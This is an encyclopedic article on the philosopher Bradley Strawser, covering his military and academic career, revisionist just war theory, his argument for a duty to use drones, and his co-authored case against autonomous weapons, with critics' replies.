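# Bradley Jay Strawser: career and work in military ethics

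## From the Air Force to the Naval Postgraduate School

Bradley Jay Strawser is an American philosopher who writes about the ethics of war. He is a US Air Force veteran and chairs the Defense Analysis Department at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, a graduate university that the US Navy runs for military officers and defence officials.

Most of Strawser's readers come to him for one of two arguments. In a 2010 paper, he argued that a military fighting for a just cause has a duty to use uninhabited aerial vehicles, or drones, which a human operator flies from a distance. In 2015, writing with the philosophers Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins, he opposed autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without a human making the particular decision. His opposition was qualified, and it predated the 2015 paper. In *Zeroing in on Drones*, a 2012 profile by the University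 of Connecticut's news service, UConn Today, he defended drones that keep a pilot out of danger in a just cause. He also rejected the suggestion that computers would improve on people because they have no emotional stake in a strike: "You need to have a human agent involved who's morally responsible."

### Service, teaching and the doctorate

Strawser spent eight years on active duty in the Air Force, part of that time as an anti-terrorism officer, according to UConn Today. During those years he also taught philosophy to future officers at the Air Force Academy in Colorado. His entry in the Naval Postgraduate School's faculty directory lists him as an instructor at the Academy from 2006 to 2008. If he left active duty when he left the Academy, he must have joined in about 2000.

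He seems to have found his subject at the Academy. On *The Ethics of Drone Warfare* (2015), an episode of the US public radio programme Philosophy Talk, he began by talking about his time there teaching students, many of whom might go on to take part in drone combat. He became an advocate of drones, but he told UConn Today that he had come to the topic suspicious of them and that his own conclusion surprised him.

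From 2008 to 2011 he taught philosophy at the University of Connecticut while working on his doctorate there. (The Naval Postgraduate School's news story about his later arrival in Monterey calls him a former professor at both the Academy and Connecticut, but the directory's title, "Instructor", fits better, since he did not yet have a PhD.) His dissertation was on the ethics of war, but he also published on many other subjects. The publications listed on his Naval Postgraduate School faculty page, *Bradley "BJ" Strawser*, include a 2011 article in metaphysics, a 2012 reading of Plato's battle of gods and giants, and two reviews of a book on human rights by the philosopher James Griffin. He describes his research profile there as "intentionally broad". "Moral Predators", the drone paper he is best known for, came out in the *Journal of Military Ethics* in December 2010, when he was a graduate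 student not long out of the Air Force and well over a year from finishing his doctorate.

He spent 2011–2012 studying the ethics of cyber warfare as a resident research fellow at the Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership in Annapolis, Maryland, which is associated with the US Naval Academy. He completed his Connecticut doctorate in 2012. UConn Today reported that spring that he already had a tenure-track job arranged at the Naval Postgraduate School and a three-year postdoctoral appointment at Oxford, which would take him to England for part of each year.

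Strawser's Oxford affiliation was with the university's Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict, and it outlasted the original three years. The Carnegie Endowment's *Bradley J. Strawser*, a short biography from his time as an assistant professor, lists him as a research associate at the institute. His Naval Postgraduate School page still listed this affiliation in about 2022, by which time he was an associate professor. Common Dreams' author biography, *Bradley J. Strawser*, describes him as a director of an organisational ethics consultancy who regularly advises senior leaders of Fortune 500 companies on ethical risk.

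### An ethicist among special operations officers

The Naval Postgraduate School's Department of Defense Analysis, which hired Strawser in 2012, is an unusual place for a philosopher to work. It focuses mainly on irregular warfare, in which at least one side consists of insurgents, terrorists, or small units working through local partners rather than a conventional army. According to its entry in the school's catalogue, the department teaches three master's programmes.

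The Special Operations and Irregular Warfare programme lasts 18 months and ends with a thesis. US Special Operations Command sponsors it, but officers from any service and specialism can apply. International students are an important element, according to the catalogue. All students take a core of strategic analysis, decision modelling, organisation theory and formal analytical methods, then pick a track, such as terrorist operations and financing, or combat systems. A second programme, Information Strategy and Political Warfare, covers psychological warfare, military deception and cyber operations, and admits federal employees and government-sponsored civilians as well as officers. The third, Applied Design for Innovation, teaches design methods for solving practical problems. The Naval Postgraduate School built it around the needs of Naval Special Warfare, the Navy's special operations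 force.

The department's students are mid-career and have operational experience, and the department has them work on current problems. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Department of Defense Analysis* web page describes a 90-day study of how ready the Army's 1st Special Forces Command was for a large-scale war in the Indo-Pacific. Students, faculty and recent graduates interviewed more than 100 practitioners in under 75 days. The researchers were serving in special operations forces, which gave them access to operational documents that an outside organisation would have struggled to get.

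John Arquilla, who chaired the department when Strawser arrived, told the Naval Postgraduate School's news service why its officers needed a philosopher. He said they practise their profession in an era of long wars against "shadowy opponents" and needed a chance to examine the ethical implications of their decisions. Strawser's courses cover critical thinking, ethical decision-making and the ethical analysis of war. He teaches largely through case studies. He described his role as getting officers to take the moral questions in their work seriously. He also said that he hates war but thinks it can sometimes be justified. In his experience, almost everyone agrees that people should think morally about war, and the controversy starts when somebody reaches a definite conclusion.

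One of his early classroom topics was cyberwar, which he had also taught at Annapolis. His students discussed whether an attacker can aim a computer virus at military targets only, and whether a computer attack could do enough damage to justify bombing in reply. Because the victim of a cyberattack often cannot tell who launched it, they also considered whether a state may hit back when it is only "pretty sure" which country was responsible. Strawser told his employer's news service that his students took such questions very seriously, but his impression is little evidence of what officers do differently after the class.

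Strawser has since risen from assistant professor to chair of the Department of Defense Analysis. *NPS Defense Analysis Department Welcomes New Chair* (Norket, 2022) reported that the historian Carter Malkasian became chair in March 2022. Michael Freeman, a specialist in terrorism, was acting chair in about March 2025, when a Naval Postgraduate School staff bulletin profiled him under that title. Strawser took over some time after that. The school's *Department of Defense Analysis* page carried a message from him as chair in June 2026, and still did in October. In it he stresses students over research, writing that "at NPS the faculty work for the students". The school also credits him on the page with the Menneken Award for Excellence in Scientific Research, nine volumes with academic presses, and research projects for the National Science Foundation, the Navy, and bodies identified only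 as "NIC" and "AISI". It calls him a leading expert in his field, though this is a department's description of its own chair.

### Just war theory and the revisionists

Strawser's classroom questions come out of just war theory. The first half of the theory covers when a country may go to war, which depends, for example, on whether it has a just cause and whether peaceful options remain. The second half covers how a country may fight, and its best-known rule is discrimination, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians. The virus example is a problem about discrimination because malicious code released into an army's network may spread to a hospital's, and nobody can call it back.

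In *The bounds of defense*, Strawser (2023) traces the dominance of liberal accounts of justified war to Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer judged the decision to go to war separately from conduct within it. He held that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill each other, whatever the merits of the war, because each poses a threat to the other. On this view, a German soldier who crossed into Belgium in August 1914 and a Belgian soldier who fired at him did nothing wrong by fighting, so long as both spared civilians and prisoners. The government in Berlin was to blame for the invasion.

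Revisionist just war theory denies that the two soldiers are equals. Its core claim is that the same moral rules govern killing in war and killing in individual defence. The philosopher most associated with it is Jeff McMahan, who wrote *Killing in War* (2009). Suppose a bank robber points a gun at a guard, and the guard draws his own. Each now threatens the other, but hardly anyone thinks the robber has gained a right to shoot the guard in self-defence. McMahan argues that if the guard does not lose his protection by posing a threat, it is hard to see why the Belgian should. In *Defensive Killing* (2014), Helen Frowe also works out when one individual may use force against another and then extends the results to war.

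The revisionists' central notion is liability. A person is liable to harm when, because of their own conduct, harm needed to stop a threat would not wrong them. The robber is liable and the guard is not. Liability differs from criminal guilt and from deserving to suffer. If the guard can stop the robber by locking a door, the robber's wickedness is no reason to shoot him. The hard cases concern people who contribute to an unjust threat but have a good excuse, such as a conscript whose government has lied to him about the war. McMahan holds that such a soldier can still be liable because he bears some responsibility for the threat he poses, even if he deserves little blame. Others find that harsh, and the disagreement over how much responsibility liability requires continues through most of the later literature.

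On Frowe's account, as Oxford University Press summarises it, civilians can be liable to attack too. A civilian who deliberately helps an unjust war effort loses their normal protection and becomes liable to attack by soldiers on the just side. Frowe takes this as a reason to revise the common view of civilians, though readers who treat civilian immunity as non-negotiable will see it as a sign that the reasoning contains a mistake.

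Proportionality requires that the harm an act does to innocent people not be excessive for the good it achieves. If a missile crew is about to fire on a town and kill fifty residents, an air strike that stops the crew but also kills one farmer nearby may well be proportionate. If the missile would hit only an empty warehouse, the same strike probably would not be. The crew's deaths do not count in the same way as the farmer's, because the crew are liable.

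Any judgement of proportionality depends on who is liable to be killed, so the revisionist view of liability makes a large difference. If the Belgian defenders are not liable, the invader has to count every one he kills and find some good that outweighs those deaths, and an invasion without a just aim offers very little. McMahan concludes that soldiers on the unjust side can almost never fight proportionately, however careful they are with civilians.

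Critics usually object that revisionism is unusable in practice. Soldiers on both sides tend to believe their cause is just and rarely have the information to check, and an army told that its every killing is wrong may see less point in sparing prisoners. McMahan responds by separating morality from law. The laws of war can continue to treat both sides alike because equal rules save lives, even though the two sides are not morally alike. This leaves revisionism with little to offer a military court, and its practical role becomes guiding individuals deciding whether to fight and commanders deciding what to ask of them.

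Strawser writes as a revisionist. His Naval Postgraduate School publication list includes a 2013 handbook chapter on revisionist theory "and the Real World", subtitled "A Cautiously Optimistic Proposal". A concern for individual rights somewhat like the revisionists' has also appeared in court. In *Rights, Wrongs and Drones*, Peter Lee discusses a June 2013 judgment in which the UK Supreme Court applied the European Convention on Human Rights to British combat operations. He argues that the judgment undermined long-standing assumptions about the status of combatants. The claimants included families of British soldiers killed in Iraq, who said the British state had failed to protect the soldiers' lives.

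## The argument for a duty to use drones

Strawser's "Moral Predators" (2010), which became famous because of American drone strikes, bases its argument on a general duty that people who give dangerous orders have to those who carry them out. From this, Strawser concluded that the just side in a war has a duty to use drones whenever they would do the job as well and as justly as crewed aircraft. He also argued that drones controlled by human pilots are not wrong in principle. In his view, any good objection to them depends on how well they work or how militaries use them, both of which can change.

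### The principle of unnecessary risk

Strawser's principle of unnecessary risk holds that if X orders Y to pursue a good goal, X must, other things being equal, choose a means that is just, does not make the world worse, and does not put Y's life in danger. The exception is danger that helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. An officer who orders someone into pointless danger therefore does wrong even if everyone survives. Olsthoorn (2022) quotes the principle in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, along with Strawser's comment that lethal risk always needs "some strong countervailing reason".

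Few people would dispute this outside war. Jenkins (2014), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, gives the example of a police department that has a bomb-disposal robot but sends a person to defuse the bomb anyway.

The principle applies only when the goal is good and the means is just, and Strawser limits the duty to protection that leaves intact "the agent's ability to act justly". NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo shows why he needs this limit. About 500 civilians died, while NATO lost no one. Olsthoorn cites the military ethicist Martin Cook, who observed that the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. Strawser's principle does not support a commander who protects crews by wronging the people below.

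Walzer goes further and thinks soldiers must accept some extra danger to spare civilians, partly to show that they are serious about sparing them. Drone pilots cannot meet that demand. However, a drone can fly lower and slower than a crewed aircraft and send back detailed pictures, so insisting on a crew might increase the danger to both pilots and villagers. Olsthoorn finds insisting on a crew unsatisfying, and it is hard to disagree, because if soldiers accept risk in order to protect civilians, they have no reason to accept it when it doesn't.

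The requirement not to make the world worse is the vaguest part of the principle. It might cover a risk that van der Linden (2016) mentions in *Arguments against Drone Warfare*. Many American drone pilots work at Creech Air Force Base outside Las Vegas and live among civilians, so an enemy who struck back at them could easily kill their neighbours.

To apply the principle to drones, Strawser needs the factual premise that a drone removes the danger to the pilot without any loss of capability or justice. Jenkins divides this premise into two claims, that sending a drone usually reduces the risk to a military's own people and that it usually does not sacrifice anything more important. He concludes that using drones is sometimes obligatory. If "usually" means in more than half of justified missions, some missions must meet both conditions, and the duty applies in those. This conclusion is much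 weaker than the subtitle of Strawser's paper, "The Duty to Employ Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles", might suggest.

According to a blog post, The Other Side of History's *Review of Strawser's "Moral Predators"* (2024), Strawser supported the factual premise with statistics indicating that drones killed far fewer noncombatants per combatant than conventional forces did, and he noted that operators can steer some drone missiles after launch. If the video were so poor that a pilot could not tell a farmer from a fighter, the premise would be false and the duty would no longer apply.

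### Poland in 1939

Strawser told UConn Today that Poland could justly have used drones, if it had had them, to resist the German invasion, and that Kuwait could have used them to resist the Iraqi one. Suppose a Polish commander in September 1939 has to destroy a bridge before a German armoured column crosses it. Twelve airmen could attack it in bombers, and each would have a one-in-four chance of dying. A drone would be just as likely to destroy the bridge and no more dangerous to the villagers nearby. Sending the bombers would lead to three Polish deaths on average and gain nothing, so the commander must send the drone.

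Different facts could change the answer. If the bombers had an 80 per cent chance of success and the drone only 40 per cent, the commander could order the airmen to go, because the risk they took would make success more likely. If the drone would kill ten villagers where the bombers would kill one, using the drone might be unjust.

Suppose a German commander had the same drone and wanted to destroy a bridge behind the Polish defenders to trap them. The drone would protect German airmen just as well, but the commander would have no duty to use it because the goal is not a good one. On the revisionist view, the commander has no right to kill the defenders, whether with a crewed aircraft or a drone. The commander can protect the German airmen by calling off the attack.

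Strawser needs McMahan's account of war for this last step. If the two sides' airmen are equals, as Walzer holds, both commanders would seem to owe their crews the same protection. A reader who accepts the principle of unnecessary risk but rejects revisionism could therefore endorse a broader duty to use drones than Strawser does.

### Fair fights

Strawser rejects the common objection that there is something dishonourable about killing an enemy who cannot hit back. He has some sympathy with the feeling but does not think it amounts to a moral argument. He replies that a soldier with a just cause "owes nothing" to an unjust enemy by way of a sporting chance, just as a guard does not owe one to a bank robber.

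Drones are also less new than they may seem, since artillery and cruise missiles already let armies kill from a safe distance. The Brooklyn Rail (2016) quotes M. Shane Riza, a US Air Force pilot, who called killing from further away "the oldest dream of the second-oldest profession". Riza nonetheless objects to riskless killing because, as van der Linden reports, he thinks soldiers gain the right to kill one another by facing the same danger. Van der Linden opposes drones but rejects this argument. If a drone strike is wrong because it belongs to an unjust campaign, the operator could not make the killing right by doing it in a shoot-out instead.

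Galliott (2012), in *Uninhabited aerial vehicles and the asymmetry objection*, makes a better version of the complaint. He argues that once the imbalance between two sides is large enough, the justification for going to war may disappear, leaving only some kind of policing. Strawser's point about chivalry does not answer this, because Galliott is asking whether there should be a war at all. The Polish case suggests a limit to Galliott's argument, since German bombs would still have fallen on Warsaw even if Poland's drone pilots had been safe. His argument seems strongest where the enemy can barely reach the country that flies the drones.

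Van der Linden objects to how drone crews watch their targets, not to the crews' safety. He argues that a cruise missile fired from a ship is just as safe for the people who fire it, yet most people find it less disturbing. Drone crews may observe someone for a long time, as a person and not just as a threat, and then kill him, which van der Linden considers inherently immoral. If he is right, Strawser's argument fails because it requires the means to be just. But crews also watch so that they can hold fire if a child walks into view. And if a man is liable to attack because of what he is planning, it is hard to see why he would stop being liable when the crew learns that he plays football with his sons.

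Strawser first replies "So be it" to the complaint that people living where drones are used will think them cowardly. He then accepts that militaries should not use drones if research showed that they made it harder to win those people over. This makes the duty depend on public opinion in places where it is difficult to measure. Olsthoorn repeats a Pakistani Taliban commander's claim that each strike brought him three or four suicide bombers, but the commander had a strong motive to say this even if it was false.

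### Wars that cost too little

Drones may also make war too easy to start, because a government that expects no casualties has less to explain to its voters. Strawser answers that any military advantage makes war easier to start, because it makes success more likely. Jenkins adds that making war politically easier can be good, and would have been if it had led a country to stop the Rwandan genocide in 1994.

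Van der Linden's example is the 2011 intervention in Libya. President Obama announced it without seeking authorisation from Congress, and van der Linden thinks that was partly because it needed no ground troops. Strawser has moved partly towards this view, saying on Philosophy Talk that the potential moral gains from drones end up allowing people to use them more carelessly.

His original reply seems too quick. Suppose a country would fight one just war without drones, but would fight that war and two unjust ones with them. Every commander who sends a drone instead of a pilot in the just war acts rightly, but building the drones may still have been a mistake. The principle of unnecessary risk concerns how to carry out an order, so it does not settle what a legislature should buy. Strawser could try to apply the requirement not to make the world worse to the two extra wars, but then the duty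 would depend on a forecast that no squadron commander is in a position to make.

*Ghost in the Machine* (2025) extends the worry to how wars end. It argues that efforts to reduce the number of combatants might increase the risk to civilians, loosen the connection between military action and political aims, and make wars harder to stop. It compares these efforts to the reliance on air and naval power that General Matthew Ridgway warned against in the 1950s. If this is right, a war that is safe for one side's soldiers could be worse overall because it lasts longer.

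### The pilot at the desk

Some critics worry that killing through a screen feels like a video game to drone pilots and makes them careless. Others worry that pilots suffer from killing people at work and then going home to dinner, which Strawser described to UConn Today as a "weird cognitive dissonance".

He replies that pilots who are in no danger are less tempted to break the rules and have time to check the target. He adds that their superiors can record everything, and he imagines teams of officers and human rights lawyers overseeing each lethal decision. If the daily commute between war and family is the problem, he suggests, the military can move the pilots closer to the fighting. That suggestion fits awkwardly with his own principle, because it would expose the pilots to physical danger for reasons that may have little to do with the mission.

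The psychiatric evidence on drone operators is fairly reassuring. In *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury*, Enemark cites a study covering 2003 to 2011 in which drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. In another study, of 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, 4.3 per cent had symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18 per cent of personnel returning from deployment.

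Enemark argues that these studies may be measuring the wrong thing, because post-traumatic stress comes from fear for one's own life and drone operators have little to fear. They may still suffer moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame of having done something they believe to be wrong, even after a killing that broke no rule. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, helped track five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan. The crew waited until the men were asleep and then killed them. Bryant later called his part in it "cowardly murder" and said he suffered from moral injury. Enemark suspects that the risk is greater in targeted killings than in strikes that protect troops under fire, because the crew watches the victim for longer and is not rescuing anybody. His article is meant to draw attention to the risk and does not estimate how common moral injury is.

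Strawser's wording of the principle covers only "potentially lethal risk", which leaves out moral injury. That seems arbitrary, because if officers should not expose people to pointless danger, they should not expose them to pointless psychological harm either. Including moral injury probably would not change the choice between a drone and a crewed bomber, since the bomber's crew could suffer it too and might also die. It matters more when the alternative is not to strike at all, because the harm to the operator is then another reason not to strike, and not striking puts no pilot in danger.

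### Targeted killing and the slide to autonomy

Strawser treats targeted killing, in which a state chooses a particular person to kill, as a matter of policy. Drones may make the practice easier, but he thinks any wrong lies in the decision to use them that way. He did not defend the American programme on this point, telling UConn Today that the CIA's killing of suspected threats was open to question because of national sovereignty and the victims' right to due process.

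Olsthoorn calls the separation between a weapon and its use "somewhat artificial". Because drones put no pilot at risk, states use them in countries such as Pakistan and Yemen, where they would not send crewed aircraft. This makes Strawser's argument hard to apply to those strikes. Under his principle, a commander should send a drone in place of a pilot. If no pilot would have gone, the drone protects nobody, and the strike needs some other justification.

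Another objection is that drones will lead to autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets. "Moral Predators" sets such weapons aside and defends only drones under human control. Strawser replies that nobody has shown that drones must lead to autonomous weapons, and he recommends that Western countries keep developing drones while banning autonomous weapons. Van der Linden claims only that militaries will come under growing pressure to reduce the human role as drones spread, because human operators tire and can process only so much data. This claim is harder to answer, since it could be true even if autonomous weapons are not inevitable. The principle of unnecessary risk might add to the pressure, since an autonomous weapon would also keep its operator out of danger.

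### The public dispute of 2012

In August 2012 the argument reached the general press. Salon's *Is drone war moral?* (2012), by the journalist Murtaza Hussain, called Strawser's arguments "both odious and wrong". It opened with drone pilots' accounts of watching a man play with his children for weeks, waiting until his family was away, killing him and then driving home. The scene is horrible, but it is a weak argument against the principle, because a crew following the rule against harming civilians would wait for the family to leave.

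The Foreign Policy Association's *The Morality and Effectiveness of US Drone Policy* argued more carefully that Strawser had answered philosophical objections while sidestepping whether the actual strikes were defensible. It described this as more serious because he worked at a military institution and had influence over officers. On this view, an abstract defence of drones helps the government justify whatever it is doing with them.

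Strawser replied in an essay called "More heat than light" that he was neither for nor against drones as such, that many American strikes were almost surely wrong, and that the United States should disclose more about them. He had already expressed similar doubts four months before the Salon article, when he told UConn Today that the real-world use of drones to deliver bombs tended not to be ethical. Even so, the critics had a point about how such arguments can be used. An official who wants to defend a drone programme can quote the duty and leave out the condition that the cause be just, and a paper with "duty" in its title makes this easier.

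### Were drones the least bad option in Pakistan?

Strawser also claimed that drones were the least bad option in Pakistan's tribal areas, where the CIA was attacking al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Unlike the Polish example, this claim could be confirmed or refuted by evidence. It depends heavily on how many civilians the strikes killed, and the main sources disagree. *The New Way of War* (Gross 2016), a law article on whether there is a duty to use drones, reports counts by the New America Foundation, a US think tank. Van der Linden uses those of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation.

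| Year | Militants killed, New America (Gross) | Civilians killed, New America (Gross) | Civilian share on those counts | Civilian share from Bureau data, with range (van der Linden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 387 | 70 | 15% | 22% (14–45%) |
| 2010 | 788 | 16 | 2% | 11% (8–26%) |
| 2011 | 420 | 62 | 13% | 14% (8–42%) |
| 2012 | 268 | 5 | 2% | 7% (3–32%) |
| 2013 | 145 | 4 or 5 | 3% | 0% (0–4%) |

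The fourth column shows civilian deaths as a share of civilian and militant deaths combined. For 2010, the two sources differ more than fivefold. New America's own figures have also varied. Gross notes that two analysts writing for the foundation in 2010 put civilian deaths in 2009 at 120, not 70. For the 51 strikes under President Bush, van der Linden puts the civilian share at 40 per cent, with a range of 28 to 81 per cent.

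Both sources show a much lower civilian share in 2013 than in 2009. Van der Linden infers that the Americans were not taking enough care at first. The drop gives some support to Strawser's distinction between the weapon and its use, because the CIA went on using drones. It also counts against how the CIA ran the campaign in the early years. If the later strikes show how careful a drone crew can be, the earlier ones were not the least bad option, even among drone strikes.

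The counts also depend on who qualifies as a militant. In what officials called signature strikes, the CIA attacked men who fitted a profile without knowing who they were. By October 2014, according to figures van der Linden cites, investigators had named only 703 of the 2,379 people killed, and identified 84 of them as members of al-Qaeda. Some of the unnamed dead may have been civilians whom the press reported as militants. Death counts also don't measure the fear that constant drone flights caused among people living below.

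The comparison with other kinds of attack is more favourable to Strawser. Van der Linden concedes that ground troops sent into Pakistan to kill the same people would have killed more civilians than the drones did. He opposes both, because he thinks that the threat was usually too small to justify military force and that the police could have dealt with it.

The claim that drones were the "least bad" option therefore seems defensible if the alternative was ground troops, but it is much less certain if the United States could have relied on police work or refrained from attacking. Settling that would require knowing how many attacks the strikes prevented and how many people they led to join militant groups, which body counts do not show. Gross cites an estimate that only one strike in seven killed a militant leader, which suggests that many strikes did little to disrupt the leadership. The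 government presumably knew more about whom it had killed and why, but Gross notes that the Obama administration refused to discuss key aspects of the programme.

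## The argument against machines that decide whom to kill

Strawser told UConn Today in 2012 that he was scared of drones that pick their own targets. His insistence on a human agent "who's morally responsible" does not explain why such a person should matter if a machine would make better decisions.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser shared the widespread aversion to autonomous weapons but found the philosophical arguments behind it often "lacking in substance", so they offered two of their own. The first is that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, and the second is that even a machine that always chose correctly would not be killing for the right reasons. Neither argument is mainly about responsibility, although that was the word Strawser had used in 2012.

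The three authors had future weapons in mind. These would make sophisticated decisions within a narrow domain, perhaps in ways that puzzled their designers, but could not play chess or pass for a human in conversation. The authors did not count the Phalanx, an automatic gun that warships use against incoming missiles. Official definitions are often broader, and *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that they already cover such guns, which navies have used for decades. It adds that increasingly autonomous systems have been widely used in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

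### The trouble with earlier objections

On his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, the philosopher John Danaher identifies two faults that the authors found in earlier arguments. First, many of the arguments were contingent, meaning that they relied on facts that could change. For example, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban, says that fully autonomous weapons could not adequately tell soldiers from civilians. Better sensors and software might solve that problem, which would remove this reason for a ban. Second, many of the arguments proved too much, because they would condemn driverless cars as well as weapons.

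The best-known argument they rejected is about responsibility. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. *Robot warfare* (Madock, 2024) sets out his answer. The programmer may have warned the army about the weapon's limits, and cannot control what an autonomous system does. The commander did not make the decision, and nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

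Purves and Jenkins reply that if a weapon never made a mistake, it would be mysterious why it mattered that nobody would be to blame if it did. They repeat this reply in a later paper with Michael Skerker, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. In the notes to the 2015 paper, the authors add that an autonomous weapon might create a "merit gap", with nobody to praise when it performed admirably. Hardly anyone would worry about that, and the authors wonder whether our habits of praise and blame are consistent.

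The reply shows that Sparrow's argument is weaker against a perfect weapon, but no army is likely to own one. It also seems to overlook that Sparrow wants someone to answer for the deaths of enemy soldiers in general, including those the weapon was right to kill. Even if the machine never erred, no one would answer for those deaths.

### Judgement without rules

The authors argue that machines cannot exercise moral judgement, because a machine could do so only if a programmer could reduce that judgement to rules, and nobody can.

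They focus mostly on the claim about rules. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however subtle, will sometimes look wrong when applied mechanically. Suppose a weapon has a rule never to fire on anyone with raised hands. A man raises his hands to signal targets to a mortar crew, so the programmer adds an exception for signalling. Then another man raises his hands to signal the crew to stop. A decent soldier could probably see the difference, but the programmer has to keep adding exceptions.

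The authors did not want to depend on McDowell's school, which is sceptical of moral rules in general, so they also cite the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who wrote that rules of conduct "cannot be so framed as to require no exceptions". Even someone with a complete list of rules would need judgement to see which rule a situation called for.

According to Danaher, the authors leave open whether judgement requires conscious experience, practical wisdom or the ability to adjust principles and intuitions until they fit together. They think computers cannot have any of these. They admit they could be mistaken, but say that if they are right, their claims hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality". That is a fair defence of calling the objection in-principle, since the possibility of refuting an argument does not make it contingent.

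Danaher's main complaint is that they overlook machine learning. A programmer can give a system many sample cases and a method for finding patterns in them, and the system can then derive its own principles without anyone writing down a moral code. This complaint has become stronger since 2015, because the most capable AI systems now get their abilities from training on data.

The authors could answer that a trained system still runs on instructions and numbers, which are a kind of code. But Arandjelović, in *A Case for ‘Killer Robots’*, asks whether the brain, like a boiling kettle, also obeys the laws of physics. If obeying physical laws doesn't stop a brain from exercising judgement, it is hard to see why running a program must stop a machine from doing so. The objection then has to rest on something brains have and computers lack, such as consciousness, and the point about rules adds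 little to it.

Arandjelović's other reply is less convincing. He says that moral judgement is hard to reduce to rules only because people judge inconsistently, and that critics therefore demand more of machines than of humans. People are inconsistent, but that does not explain McDowell's cases, in which the rule seems to give the wrong answer and the person the right one.

Susanne Burri avoids the dispute about rules. In *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?* (2017), a chapter that Arandjelović quotes, she argues that an autonomous weapon need not be a sophisticated moral thinker, as long as a conscientious commander uses it only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. For example, an officer might release a weapon against warships in an empty stretch of sea, but not in a town. This seems right, so a lack of moral judgement could at most rule out some uses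 of the weapons.

### The racist and the sociopath

The authors' other argument applies even if a machine could choose its targets as well as a person, or better. Just war theory has long required governments to go to war with the right intention, and not to use a real injustice as a pretext for, say, seizing land. Purves and colleagues extend this requirement to each decision to kill in battle, citing Augustine, Aquinas and Thomas Nagel's 1972 essay "War and Massacre". They draw on theories of action in which acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire, or at least an attitude of treating something as a reason. They think a computer can have none of these, so it cannot act for reasons and therefore cannot kill for the right ones.

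They use two imaginary soldiers to show why this matters. One, the racist soldier, fights for a just cause, such as his country's defence, but does so because he hates the enemy. He kills many enemy soldiers and never breaks the rules of war. The authors expect readers to think it wrong to send him to fight, and say this is probably because of his reasons for fighting.

The sociopathic soldier also defends his country against an invasion, perhaps because he loves following orders. He gets no pleasure from killing, but he does not see other people's suffering as a reason against doing anything. A passage quoted in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dombrovszki, 2021) makes clear that he spares civilians and fights proportionately. Madock describes him as killing indiscriminately, which would ruin the example, since everyone already objects to that. He is closer to a machine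 than the racist is, because neither he nor a machine hates anybody.

The authors use a more ordinary example, from the philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum, to support the idea that motives matter because they can change what kind of act someone performs. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful.

In *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, Simpson (2024) calls the right-reasons argument unsound. The comparison with the sociopath is an obvious place to look for a flaw. According to Arandjelović, Burri rejects it because the sociopath behaves well only while his superiors give him decent orders, whereas the machine is assumed to be perfect. Readers may be uneasy about the sociopath because of what he would do under a worse officer. Stipulating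 that he never gets a bad order may not remove that unease, and we can infer little from it about a machine that would reliably choose well.

The sociopath is also a person, and we expect people to care about killing, whereas nobody complains that an artillery shell lacks the right reasons. The authors can reply that a shell does not choose whom to hit, but if a machine has no beliefs or desires, it is unclear that it chooses in the sense that requires a reason. They come close to raising this difficulty in a note on driverless cars, where they admit that asking what a car should do may sound like asking what an avalanche should do.

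The commander who sends the machine does have reasons, and Dombrovszki argues that it may be enough if those reasons are right. The authors could answer that a commander cannot have a reason for killing a particular person when the machine will pick that person later. But a gunner who shells a barracks does not know who is inside either. Unless the authors are willing to condemn the gunner too, this looks like the weakest point in their argument.

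Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, compares the machines with actual soldiers. Ordinary troops will probably act for the right reasons, but some may not, so he thinks it is better to send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. Purves and Jenkins have since conceded much of this, writing in a paper with Skerker that the objection "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines.

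### Moral agents that feel nothing

Recent work also challenges the claim that machines cannot act for reasons. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) lists the 2015 paper among works that tie moral agency to conscious experience, and argues that an entity could be a moral agent without such experience. On Semler's account, a moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and none of these abilities requires consciousness.

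The argument about action bears most directly on these weapons. Believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything, and a teacher can want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling that want. If beliefs and desires need not be felt, a machine without feelings might have them and act on them.

Semler does not claim that existing AI systems are moral agents, and thinks that having a moral concept requires being able to apply it in sophisticated ways, as humans do. Purves and colleagues have some room to reply, because they never settled on consciousness as the one thing that moral judgement requires. But if Semler is right, whether a weapon can kill for the right reasons depends on how engineers build it. That would make the objection contingent, which Purves and colleagues set out to avoid.

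Madock argues that a machine capable of human-level moral reasoning would deserve the same consideration as a human soldier, so an army would gain nothing by sending the machine instead. Semler's account suggests a reply to this argument, since an agent that feels nothing cannot suffer, and it is not obvious that an army would wrong it by putting it in danger. Purves and colleagues had a larger worry, suggesting that if such a machine became an excellent moral agent, people might be obliged to let it make all their moral decisions.

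### Driverless cars

A driverless car may also have to make a decision that kills someone, and it would not act for the right reasons either. Purves and colleagues did not want to condemn the cars, which they thought might be safer than human drivers because they react faster and do not get tired. They noted that Google's cars had driven 700,000 miles on public roads without an accident, and said they would have expected a human driver to have about two and a half accidents over that distance.

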